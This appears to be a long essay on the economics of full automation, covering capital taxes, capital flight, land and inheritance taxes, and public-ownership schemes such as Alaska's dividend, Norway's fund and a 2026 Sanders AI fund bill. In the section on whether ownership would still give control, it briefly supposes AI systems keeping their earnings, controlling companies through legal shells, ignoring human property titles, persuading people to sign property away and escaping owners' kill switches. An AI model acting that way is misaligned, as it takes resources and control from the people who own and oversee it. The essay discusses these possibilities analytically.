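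Pensions are imperfect evidence, either way one reads them. Most pensioners worked and paid tax for decades, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, but rich people might never expect to live on a basic income. Governments are also usually less generous to the long-term unemployed than to pensioners, although both groups vote. But under full automation, the people who needed support would be a large majority, so they could win any fair election.

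Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and that reason would disappear if machines did both. People also tend to think income from inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) similarly thinks that economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond could soften the effects of AI on advanced democracies.

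Trammell and Patel add that people whom nobody needs for production can still have power because they could cause destruction. Someone with access to AI might be able to make a biological weapon, which would give the rich a reason to keep other people content. A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under their essay that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its population might also prefer a smaller one. These objections seem right, and a society that fed people only to stop them from releasing a virus would not be very secure.

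*Position* recommends passing AI taxes soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. An early law would help if people came to rely on the payments it funded and voted to protect them, as they do with pensions. But a later government could repeal the law, so people would still need political power to keep it.

### What a tax on capital would do to growth

Governments would also have to replace much of their revenue. Taxes on company profits made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and most of the rest came from wages and consumer spending. With no wages to tax, governments would have to tax capital, land or the spending of people who own capital or land.

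Economists usually object that taxing capital discourages saving. Today a lower saving rate makes a country poorer but does not permanently slow its growth, which comes mainly from technology that makes workers more productive. Under full automation, growth would come from machines that build more machines, so if owners saved less and built fewer machines, there would also be fewer machines to build the next ones.

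Suppose a country has capital worth 100, which earns 20 per cent a year after wear and tear. Owners save half of their after-tax income and spend the rest. The government gives the tax revenue to people who spend all of it. Without a tax, capital would grow by 10 per cent a year.

| Tax on capital income | Growth per year | Revenue in the first year | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
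| 20% | 8% | 4 | 19 | 188 |
| 40% | 6% | 8 | 26 | 147 |
| 60% | 4% | 12 | 26 | 85 |
| 80% | 2% | 16 | 24 | 43 |

The lowest tax eventually raises the most money, but people without wages could not wait fifty years for it. A government could start with a high rate while the country was relatively poor and lower it later, though owners would have to believe that it would. The tax would also slow growth less if the government invested some of the revenue in new machines. If recipients saved half of their money too, capital would grow by 10 per cent at any of these rates, unless small savers earned lower returns.

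### Who would pay it?

Albrecht makes a different objection, that workers can end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return, as he assumes, they respond to a tax by letting the stock of machines shrink until the remaining ones earn enough to cover it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

A tax on capital income can leave workers worse off even if they receive all of the revenue. Suppose a country's output is 100, with 66.7 going to wages and 33.3 to owners, and the elasticity of substitution is 1. If the government taxes capital income at 20 per cent, each machine has to earn 25 per cent more before tax to give its owner the same return. This requires the stock of capital to fall by 28 per cent. Output then falls to 89.4 and wages to 59.6, while the tax raises 6. With all of the revenue added to their wages, workers would have 65.6, compared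 with 66.7 before the tax.

This happens only in the long run, because owners cannot unbuild the machines they already have, and only if savers respond very strongly. Moll and colleagues assumed a weaker response in their model of automation, and in that case owners would bear more of the tax.

Albrecht argues that AI would make capital harder to tax, since machines that can easily multiply or move can also easily disappear when taxed. This is a serious objection to high capital taxes during a transition in which most people still live on wages, but it is much weaker under full automation. Wages would then be such a small part of income that a fall in them would not matter much. Machines would also earn about the same return however many there were, so owners could not raise the return by building fewer. If capital earned 20 per cent and savers wanted at least 4, a tax on the return would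 have to exceed 80 per cent before they had reason to run down their fortunes.

A tax on consumption could avoid the penalty on saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10 per cent by waiting a year. With a 25 per cent tax on every purchase, the person can buy $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still brings 10 per cent more. Growiec and colleagues report work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in which governments rely mainly on consumption taxes while the labour share is falling. Capital taxes become necessary later if AI systems use many of the resources for purposes other than human consumption.

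Trammell and Patel see two problems with taxing consumption. Rich people could put off spending until a government lowered the rate, and the tax would leave them in control of their capital in the meantime. An owner who reinvested almost everything would pay very little while becoming more powerful.

A family that supplied its own needs could be even harder to tax. Carvalho imagines the owners of a car factory who stop selling cars and build robots to clean their house, grow their food and make their clothes. They have no sales, profits or employees, so the usual taxes raise nothing. The government would have to tax the robots, the land or the electricity instead. Growiec and colleagues say one advantage of an energy tax is that electricity meters already exist.

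They are more doubtful about taxing the use of AI software, at least in the long run. They expect software to become abundant and computers and robots to stay relatively scarce, so most income would go to the owners of the hardware. A government could also sell permits to build robots and computing capacity, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. Permits would be harder to evade because owners would have to pay before building anything.

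### How quickly could capital leave?

Most owners could avoid a tax by leaving their existing factories in place and building new ones in another country. Trammell and Patel point out that shifting capital abroad this way takes a long time when capital grows slowly and very little time when it grows fast.

Suppose an investor has one factory in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all profits in the other. If the factories earn 5 per cent a year and never wear out, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If they earn 100 per cent, this takes about seven months.

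Capital moves abroad faster when factories wear out, because the investor can also spend the replacement money there. The table shows how long the low-tax country takes to have twice as much capital. Returns are measured after setting aside money for replacements, and the calculation ignores the tax payments themselves.

| Return per year | No wear | 10% wears out each year | 30% wears out each year |
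|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Short-lived equipment can therefore move quickly even without extraordinary growth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year. An owner keeping up with competitors would replace them often, even if they still worked.

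After ten years without wear, the low-tax country would have a little over twice as much capital at a 5 per cent return, and about two thousand times as much at 100 per cent. The high-tax country would still have its original factory and be no poorer, but it would have missed nearly all of the growth.

Since factories without workers could stand almost anywhere, Trammell and Patel suggest that owners might eventually build at sea or in space, beyond any government's territory. But owners would still need electricity, minerals and a government that would not seize the factory, and a country that offered these could charge for them.

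Companies can also move profits without moving machines. If a British subsidiary earns £100 million and pays £90 million to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to use its software, Britain can tax only the remaining £10 million. Carvalho expects countries other than the United States to have particular trouble with this, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

A government could instead tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. An owner who moved a factory abroad but stayed in the country would then still owe the tax. People generally care more about where they live than about where their capital is, but some of the richest would move. The government would also need foreign banks and companies to report what its residents own.

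### Land and inheritance

Land and ore in the ground cannot move, and taxing them does not reduce the amount that exists. A tax on their rental value therefore avoids the two main drawbacks of taxing machines, although it can be hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

Revenue from taxing natural resources is limited, because nobody would want to own a field that cost more in tax than it could earn in rent. Natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income. Taxing all of that away would leave the other 95 per cent as unequal as before, so Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would not be enough to contain inequality. Taxing urban land would add revenue, though the land's value might fall if jobs disappeared.

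Five per cent would still cover much of the cost of feeding people. At present world output, it would give everyone about $750 a year. If output were ten times as large and the share stayed the same, it would give everyone about $7,500. Governments would have to take the entire rent and share it across borders. A farmer whose only asset was a hectare of land would lose its rental value, just as big landowners would lose theirs.

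Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they saved for their own old age but did not live to spend. They propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby.

An inheritance tax works slowly, however. A fortune that grows by 8 per cent a year becomes ten times as large in thirty years, so a family that loses half of it at each death is still five times as rich after a generation. The tax would collect even less if owners lived much longer or put their wealth into trusts that never expired.

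### Agreements between governments

If all countries taxed capital at the same rate, owners would gain nothing by moving it. But as Albrecht points out, they could still save less, so an agreement on a common rate would not prevent slower growth.

Large countries have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30 per cent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland largely gave up its bank secrecy. Governments have had less success agreeing on a common tax rate. More than 130 countries accepted a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies in 2021, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

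Trammell and Patel expect international tax agreements to become harder to enforce. Tax havens today are mostly small, and larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. A country that attracted most of the world's self-copying factories could soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it, and perhaps a stronger army. Trammell and Patel hope AI might help governments detect cheating and make believable promises to one another, but they call this hope tenuous.

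For a while, a few governments could do a lot without a worldwide treaty. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the United States could tax much of it by itself. That would help Americans if their government chose to share the revenue. People in Kenya or Bangladesh would have no vote in that decision, and their governments could tax only what the companies built, sold or owned there.

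## Would legal ownership still give people control of the machines?

Plans to tax the owners of automated factories and fears that owners would escape the tax both assume that owners could still control their machines. Drago and Laine expect capital to give its holders more power than ever, because they could use money to get things done more effectively. Today they often have to hire talented people first, which is hard. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. A rich person who knows little about rockets cannot easily tell which engineers are the best, and some of the best care too much about their own projects to work for whoever pays most. With AI, anyone who could pay for enough computers could run a thousand copies of the best engineer.

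The same change would make it harder to rise without money. Investors now fund gifted founders because they lack the founders' talent themselves. An investment fund that could start hundreds of companies run by AI systems would not need founders. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the argument's conclusion that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so the inequality in wealth at the time of automation would last for ever. Trammell and Patel, who expect richer families to save more and earn more, think the gaps would widen.

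### What happened to the landowners

Critics of this view point out that an earlier class of owners had similar advantages and lost its position anyway. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed families owned most of Britain's capital and controlled its Parliament. They were well placed to provide the large investments that canals, mines and factories needed, yet two centuries later they had little power left. The critics argue that the new wealth came from assets that had hardly existed before, and that owning land did not give these families ownership of those assets.

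Figures for British farmland support much of this. Piketty estimated that the country's farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700, but today it is worth less than a tenth of one year's. If a family had kept 1 per cent of the farmland throughout, the value of its holding would have fallen from about 4 per cent of a year's national income to less than 0.1 per cent.

But the decline began late. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein used records of the estates people left at death and found that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Many of them had coal under their fields or towns growing on them. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents, and governments that answered to a much larger electorate raised the top rate of tax on inheritances from 8 per cent in 1894 to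 40 per cent in 1919. Voters therefore caused some of the decline that the critics attribute to new kinds of capital. Families with land in the right place kept their fortunes. The Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest in Britain.

Trammell and Patel also mention that wealth and power passed from the landed aristocracy to a middle class. The people who rose had skills that landlords lacked, and under full automation nobody could rise that way. For capital owners to decline as the landowners did, somebody or something else would have to get hold of the new assets.

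### Gains that slip past the owners

An obvious precaution is to own a little of everything. A landowner in 1800 could not do this. A saver today can buy an index fund, but the fund misses the early growth of private companies. Suppose the fund's companies are worth 100 in total and a new private company is worth 1. If the private company grows to 100 while the others stand still, the fund's companies fall from 99 to 50 per cent of the total value. Buying the new company's shares then does not recover the missed growth, because the fund pays the new price.

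Owners can also miss out on part of what their own property produces. A landlord who knows that a field earns a farmer £100 a year can charge £95 for it. But if a manufacturer wants the field for a factory that will earn £1,000, a landlord who doesn't know this may let it for £120. The manufacturer keeps £880 and can use it to buy land of his own. Critics expect data centre owners to be like the landlord, and AI systems to be like the manufacturer. An owner could prevent this only by knowing exactly what each tenant could pay, which would be hardest when the economy was changing fastest.

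Small losses of this kind would add up. Suppose people own everything at the start and total wealth doubles repeatedly. With each doubling, a fixed share of the gain on people's wealth goes to AI systems, which reinvest it.

| Part of each gain that people lose | People's share after 10 doublings | After 50 doublings | People's wealth after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | × 974 |
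| 10% | 60% | 8% | × 613 |
| 50% | 6% | Under 0.0001% | × 58 |

In the bottom row, people become 58 times richer but lose almost all of their relative position. They could buy far more bread and machinery than before, but they might be unable to outbid AI systems for land or to influence a government that depended on AI wealth.

The calculation applies only if AI systems can keep what they earn. An owned robot's earnings go to its owner, and a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to build a system that keeps its own wages. An AI system cannot own property in its own name today, but it might be able to control a company that does. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that the company must do whatever a particular program decides, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt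 that courts would accept this.

### Would anyone enforce the titles?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but objects to the premises they leave unstated. Their conclusion requires people to remain the main owners of capital and keep investing sensibly in a world of far more capable minds. It also requires property claims to be respected, even claims to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems with a right to own capital would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it. Without that right, they would find it hard to do business, and the property system might work badly. He adds that the heavy wealth taxes Trammell and Patel recommend are a mild way of not respecting property.

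Trammell and Patel had already made their claim conditional. They wrote that they wanted to explore what follows if capital drives growth and Piketty's model of inequality applies, without trying to combine this with every other thought about AGI. This is a reasonable way to study one problem, and it means Mowshowitz's objection limits their conclusion but does not refute it.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that readers tend to forget such conditions. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he imagines a forecast that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, so that all ten would be right only 0.6 per cent of the time. This exaggerates the problem because it treats the assumptions as independent, and a world where courts still enforce contracts is probably also one where people still own companies. His stronger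 argument, which Christiano also stresses, is that a legal title depends on somebody enforcing it, since it is often just a row in a database that a state or a company runs.

The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen expects that nobody would enforce such property titles. In *On owning galaxies*, he compares human owners with the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from Spanish soldiers. Even an AI that respected contracts, he writes, could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Alexander replied in the comments that AI systems might follow the rules their developers give them, which include obeying national law. Policymakers and company boards would then still be in charge. Most of them would have property to protect, and nobody would have much time to design a new economic system during such a rapid change. Another commenter expected the small committee in charge of the AI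 to replace shareholders as the ruling class. So even if the machines obey people, those people may not be the shareholders.

### Reasons for AI systems to respect property

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel also argues that people's whole stake in an automated economy, including any basic income funded by taxing AI, depends on AI systems keeping to human laws. He compares AI systems to well-paid Americans, who hand over about a fifth of their income to retired people they have never met because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would leave them worse off. AI systems might pay for the same reason, as long as the tax was not too high and breaking away meant losing access to human factories and power supplies.

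That access would be worth less once AI systems had their own factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi, who works for an AI company, gives a reason AI systems might still respect human ownership even if people had nothing useful to sell. He says the other 49 American states don't vote to seize all the property in Alaska, which he puts at about a trillion dollars, because everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. He thinks AI systems with property of their own would reason similarly. Each model would expect newer ones to make it obsolete, so it would not want a rule that owners lose their property when they stop being useful.

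The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that AI systems would expect to be the next to lose their property. He argued that they could take property only from owners who did no useful work, and that engineers might be able to upgrade an old AI system in ways that would not work on a human brain. Assadi answered that if AI systems could keep improving, people might be able to as well, for instance as digital copies of their brains.

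The settlement of North America and Australia supports Filan's argument. Settlers took land from indigenous peoples for generations while their courts protected the settlers' property from one another. Owners can evidently feel secure while others lose their property, as long as they can clearly tell the two groups apart, and people and machines are about as easy to tell apart as any two groups.

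### Owners who no longer decide

People could also keep legal ownership of the machines but lose control of them. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how this had happened to shareholders. They found that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and 58 per cent of their combined wealth. Ownership had become so scattered that the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of 1 per cent of its stock.

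A shareholder with a few shares seldom travelled to the annual meeting and signed a form that let a committee vote for him. The managers appointed the committee, so they could in effect choose the directors who were supposed to supervise them. Shareholders still received dividends and could easily sell their shares, but they no longer decided what the company did.

Managers do not always have this much freedom. *Corporate Ownership around the World* (1999), by Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, found that a family or the state controlled many large companies in rich countries. More recently, some founders have kept control through shares with extra votes. If managers run a company badly, someone can also buy it and dismiss them. This threat works only if outsiders can tell that the company is doing badly and know how to run it better. Both would be harder if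 the managers were AI systems that understood the business far better than any person did. An owner could have another AI check their work, but would then have to trust that AI.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* gives the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. A program replaces its inventor, robots replace its workers and another program replaces its chief executive. Each step raises profits, so the shareholders approve. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which starts making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. By the end, the company may be doing nothing that any person wants, although nobody has broken a law or a contract.

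Alexander does not think people would necessarily disappear from such an economy. The first companies exist to sell to people, and later ones to sell to those companies. If one fund owns another, the chain of shareholders should eventually reach a person. But a company that uses robots to make steel and one that uses steel to make robots might accidentally end up trading only with each other. A long chain of ownership could also distort how the original owner's wishes are carried out. If each of a hundred companies carried out 99 per cent of the wishes passed down to it, the last would carry out only 37 per cent of the original owner's.

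Some chains of ownership already do not end in a person. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the German engineering company Bosch, and nobody owns the foundation. People still run the foundation, though they could in principle let a program make their decisions.

One of Alexander's examples of an automated company was the DAO, a leaderless investment fund whose members voted on where to put its money. It raised about $150 million in 2016 and ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps shared financial records. Within weeks, somebody used a flaw in the fund's program to take about a third of the money. The program was supposed to protect the members' property without any human authority, but they got their money back because most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers agreed to change the records.

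Trammell and Ho describe a more direct form of control, in which a machine's owner can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it with what they call a kill switch. They acknowledge that kill switches could be extremely dangerous on critical equipment. A kill switch would not depend on a court or a database, but it would protect the owner only as long as whoever operated the machine could not disconnect it.

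### Who would be worse off?

If AI systems ran companies and kept paying dividends, shareholders would still receive nearly all the income. But the power to set terms or refuse to sell would pass from them to whoever or whatever directed the machines. This would not help a customer who needs food, because an owner who wants money has a reason to sell, and people can shame, sue or imprison an owner who behaves badly. None of that would work on a program, so a government would have to fine the company or cut off its electricity, and it would need machines it still controlled.

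If legal titles became meaningless, today's owners would lose the most money, but small savers might suffer more. A billionaire might hire guards or buy a place among the people who controlled the machines. A retired nurse with shares in a pension fund could do neither, and her pension might be all she had. People without any property would be at risk too, because a basic income depends on a government that can identify the owners of machines and make them pay. Poor people who owned something valuable would lose their one advantage over richer people who didn't. The farmer who could let a hectare for 40 sacks of grain would have no more to bargain with than the tenant once nobody enforced the deed.

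## What would change if ownership were shared?

If courts kept enforcing legal titles, one way to stop a few owners from receiving everything would be to give many more people title to capital. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people, from least to most. Philanthropy gives them none, because the owners decide what to hand over. Universal basic income comes next, followed by sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds that let the state vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital puts the shares in citizens' own names. Under the last proposal, each citizen also has a kill switch for some of the equipment and could use it much as workers use a strike.

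| Scheme | Who gets the income | Harsh terms or refusal to sell | Who can overrule the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | People whom owners choose to help | No protection | Nobody |
| Universal basic income | Everyone, while the law lasts | Buyers have money, but monopolists can still overcharge them | Voters, through taxes and laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which may share it | The state can vote for better terms | The state, as lawmaker and shareholder |
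| Universal basic capital | Everyone who keeps their shares | Shareholders can act if they organise | Voters, and citizens as shareholders |
| Capital with kill switches | Everyone who keeps their equipment | Owners can stop a machine but not make another company sell | Each owner, directly |

A basic income would greatly reduce income inequality but do little to limit market power. The monopolist who charged 51 for something that cost 2 could charge the same price to people spending their basic income. If a town could not build more homes, landlords could collect part of the payment as higher rent.

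Shares have an advantage over taxes when companies can move. A country that taxes a factory loses revenue if the company builds its next one abroad, but a shareholder's dividends come from both factories. Shares would not guarantee control over the company, though. The scattered railroad investors Berle and Means described legally owned the company but made almost none of its decisions. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that citizens might have more control if a democratic state voted one large stake than if millions of them held shares separately.

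### Payments and shares

A government can end a basic income by leaving it out of the next budget. Taking away people's shares is harder, because courts in most democracies would require compensation and other shareholders would fear for their own property. This is the main reason to expect universal basic capital to last longer than a basic income.

But whoever controls a company can make its shares worth less without taking any of them. If citizens own all 100 shares in a company and its directors sell 900 new ones cheaply to a friend, the citizens' stake falls to 10 per cent. The directors could also stop paying dividends. Small shareholders need courts that will block this, so shares protect people better from a hostile legislature than from a state whose courts no longer work.

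People might also sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast and few people knew what a share was, so many sold their vouchers for very little or gave them to investment funds that disappeared. Even without such chaos, ownership could become concentrated quite quickly. If 5 per cent of the remaining shareholders sold everything each year, only about a fifth would still own shares after thirty years. Children born in the meantime would own nothing unless somebody gave them shares.

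A ban on selling would prevent this. In 1971 the United States settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new regional and village corporations. They could not sell the shares for twenty years, and before the ban expired, Congress extended it but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Such a rule keeps ownership widespread but can hurt people with good reasons to sell. Someone with $20,000 in shares earning 5 per cent and $20,000 of debt at 20 per cent would save $3,000 a year by selling the shares and paying off the debt.

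Trammell and Ho ask why a government should hand out capital when it could pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. Many people might save too little because they are used to living on wages or trust the payments to continue. People's investment choices also affect others. Non-voting shares usually cost slightly less than voting ones, and one saver loses almost nothing by buying them, but if every saver did so, a few people would control the companies. A state fund could also buy into private companies that small savers cannot invest in.

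### Meade's mixture

To reach his preferred mix of private and state ownership, Meade proposed taxing gifts and inheritances more heavily when they went to people who were already rich. A wealthy person could then reduce the tax by leaving money to several poorer people. The state would build up its own property, for example by running budget surpluses.

Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways in the 1940s but compensated the owners with interest-bearing government stock, so the state gained control without gaining much income. In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade proposed the reverse, which he called topsy-turvy nationalisation. The state would own about half of the country's capital, leave private managers to run the companies, and use the return to pay every citizen a social dividend.

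Private and public property make up for each other's weaknesses. People can lose private property through bad luck or bad judgement, while a state dividend reaches everybody, including newborns. But a person who lived entirely on the dividend would depend on the government.

The table uses the American wealth figures to estimate roughly how big such a fund would have to be. It assumes that nobody earns wages, and that the fund takes the same proportion of everyone's capital and divides its income equally.

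| Fund's share of all capital | Richest tenth receive | Poorer half receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 2% |
| 10% | 63% | 7% |
| 25% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 39% | 26% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

A fund that owned a quarter of the country's capital could keep the poorer half's share of income at about its current 14 per cent, even after full automation.

A fund that owned 25 per cent of all capital would have to reinvest some of its earnings to keep that share. If capital earned 10 per cent a year and private owners reinvested half of their income, their capital would more than quadruple in thirty years. If the fund paid out everything it earned, it would not grow, and its share would fall to about 7 per cent. So citizens would have to accept smaller payments at first, which is difficult for people who have no other income.

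### Would employee ownership be enough?

In *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015), the labour economist Richard Freeman argued that workers should own part of the capital that replaces them, through shares, stock options or a cut of the profits. He did not want them to rely on government redistribution, because he saw little sign that governments were moving towards it.

Much of the evidence for his proposal comes from research he did with Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse. They surveyed more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies and found that people with a larger financial stake in their company were less likely to look for another job and more willing to confront a colleague who was not working. The benefits were greatest where employees also had a say in decisions and managers did not watch them closely. A 2016 review by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 102 samples of firms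 and found a small positive correlation (0.04) between employee ownership and firm performance. Sharing ownership evidently did not hurt these companies, but the studies give little reason to expect a large gain.

Full automation would remove the source of that gain, because there would be no employees left to work harder. Former employees would still have their shares. For example, a haulage firm might pay 100 drivers £30,000 a year each and then replace them with driverless lorries that cost £1 million a year more to run than the old ones. The firm saves £2 million a year. If the drivers own 30 per cent of the firm, each gets an extra £6,000 a year in place of a £30,000 wage. Even that may not last, because other hauliers can buy the same lorries and cut their prices.

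Employee ownership also leaves out children, pensioners and people who were already unemployed. It would be worth most to the staff of AI companies, who are few and mostly well paid. A worker whose savings are all in their employer's shares can lose their job and savings at once, as many employees of the energy company Enron did in 2001. Freeman's proposal is best suited to the years before full automation, when workers can still bargain for shares.

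### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The fund began in 1976 with oil money and is now worth over $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident. It invests mostly outside Alaska, so residents own a small part of companies worldwide, although they cannot sell their part or vote its shares.

In the best-known study of how the dividend affects work, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments started. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggested that some people worked less, while others found work because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. A later study by Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi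 and Matthew Reimer found that women worked somewhat fewer hours after the payments arrived.

These results are evidence against the fear that people stop working as soon as they receive unearned money. But the dividend is far too small to live on, so the results don't show how people in Alaska would respond to a payment they could live on. Under full automation, whether people kept working would hardly matter, because nobody would need them to work.

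Alaska also shows how easily a government can cut a payment. The state constitution protects the money paid into the fund, and a law from the 1980s sets a formula for the dividend. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Oil revenue later collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the money each year, regardless of the formula.

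Since then Alaskans have argued about the dividend almost every year. The state has no income tax, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have given them roughly $3,800. The state kept the fund's capital intact throughout, but residents lost most of the payment.

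### Norway's spending rule

Norway's fund is worth more than 20 trillion kroner, and the government spends part of its return on public services instead of paying dividends to individuals. Trammell and Ho compare this with universal basic services, a proposal to give people necessities directly. Under full automation, these necessities would have to include food and housing, which people in Norway mostly buy themselves.

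Under a rule from 2001, the government should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. It set this return at 4 per cent of the fund's value and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. At 3 per cent, a fund worth $300,000 per citizen provides $9,000 per citizen a year. That amount covers about a quarter of the government's budget. Ministers can spend more in a recession and less in a boom, so a fall in share prices does not immediately force cuts to public services such as hospitals.

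The rule protects the fund's value but not its share of the world's capital. If that capital grew by 10 per cent a year and Norway spent its whole return, the fund's share would keep shrinking. Norway would get no poorer, but it might have trouble buying scarce things, such as land abroad, that richer owners also wanted.

The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and buys none in Norway. A country without a large AI company can evidently own part of those in other countries if it has the money. The fund's small stakes give it little power over companies. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth up to $1 trillion, but it held only about 1 per cent of Tesla, and other shareholders approved the package.

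Politics affects even this carefully run fund. It had long sold shares in companies that broke its ethical rules. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed those rules, because ministers feared that the fund might have to sell its large stakes in American technology companies that did business with Israel. Norway depended on income from those companies, which made it more expensive to object to what they did.

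### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make the American public the largest shareholder in AI. A company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the total. For example, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

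The bill covers data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robots as well as chatbots, which would give the public a stake in the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to copy. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, so Google could not keep its AI models and its advertising business in the same company. A company usually could not avoid the tax by moving its head office abroad if the same shareholders kept more than half of its stock.

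The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including any founder's shares that carry extra votes. If a company had 217 votes and its founder held 130 of them, it would have to issue shares with another 217 votes to the fund, and the founder's share of the vote would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. The fund would hold exactly half the votes, enough to block a decision but not to pass one on its own.

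Seven commissioners would cast these votes and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to consider workers, public safety, competition and the environment as well as the companies' solvency. Other shareholders could not sue the fund's board representatives for putting these goals ahead of profit.

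Sen. Bernie Sanders has introduced legislation to create an AI sovereign wealth fund with an estimated value of $7 trillion, or about $20,500 for every American (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion, and Sanders proposes using this for payments of more than $1,000 a person, according to Newsday. Congress would decide how to divide the money between these payments and things such as housing and health care.

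It is not clear where the cash would come from. The fund would own shares, and the bill does not allow payments that would require selling them. Young AI companies usually spend any profits on growth. If the companies paid 1 per cent of their value in dividends, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $205 a person. The commissioners could press for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies with less to spend on data centres.

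Valuation is a related problem because many AI companies have no public share price. The Treasury could use the price from the last sale of a few shares, but that can be very different from what a buyer would pay for half of the company. Sanders's fund would average its value over one year, compared with five for Alaska's, so payments could fall quickly in a crash. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, the $1,000 payment would fall to about $500 within two years.

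The tax could also discourage investors from putting new money into AI. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose the public and private investors each own half of a company worth 200, and the company raises 20 by selling new shares. Once the fund has received its shares, the public's half is worth 110. The new investors have 20, and the old private investors have 90, down from 100. Half of all new money goes to the public at the old investors' expense. To avoid this, companies would probably borrow more or pay their staff in cash instead of shares.

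Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, mentions reduced investment and property rights among the common objections. The property rights objection also points to a weakness in universal basic capital. A legislature that could take half of every AI company through a tax could presumably also take shares that the state had given citizens, although this would anger many more voters.

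Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill had no number yet when its text came out on 18 June. Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans were in power.

### The White House and the AI companies

The Trump administration has also shown interest in public ownership, though not on Sanders's terms. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites an estimate by the free-market Cato Institute that the government already has some kind of stake in 20 companies. In June, Trump talked about making the public a partner of the AI companies and said Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

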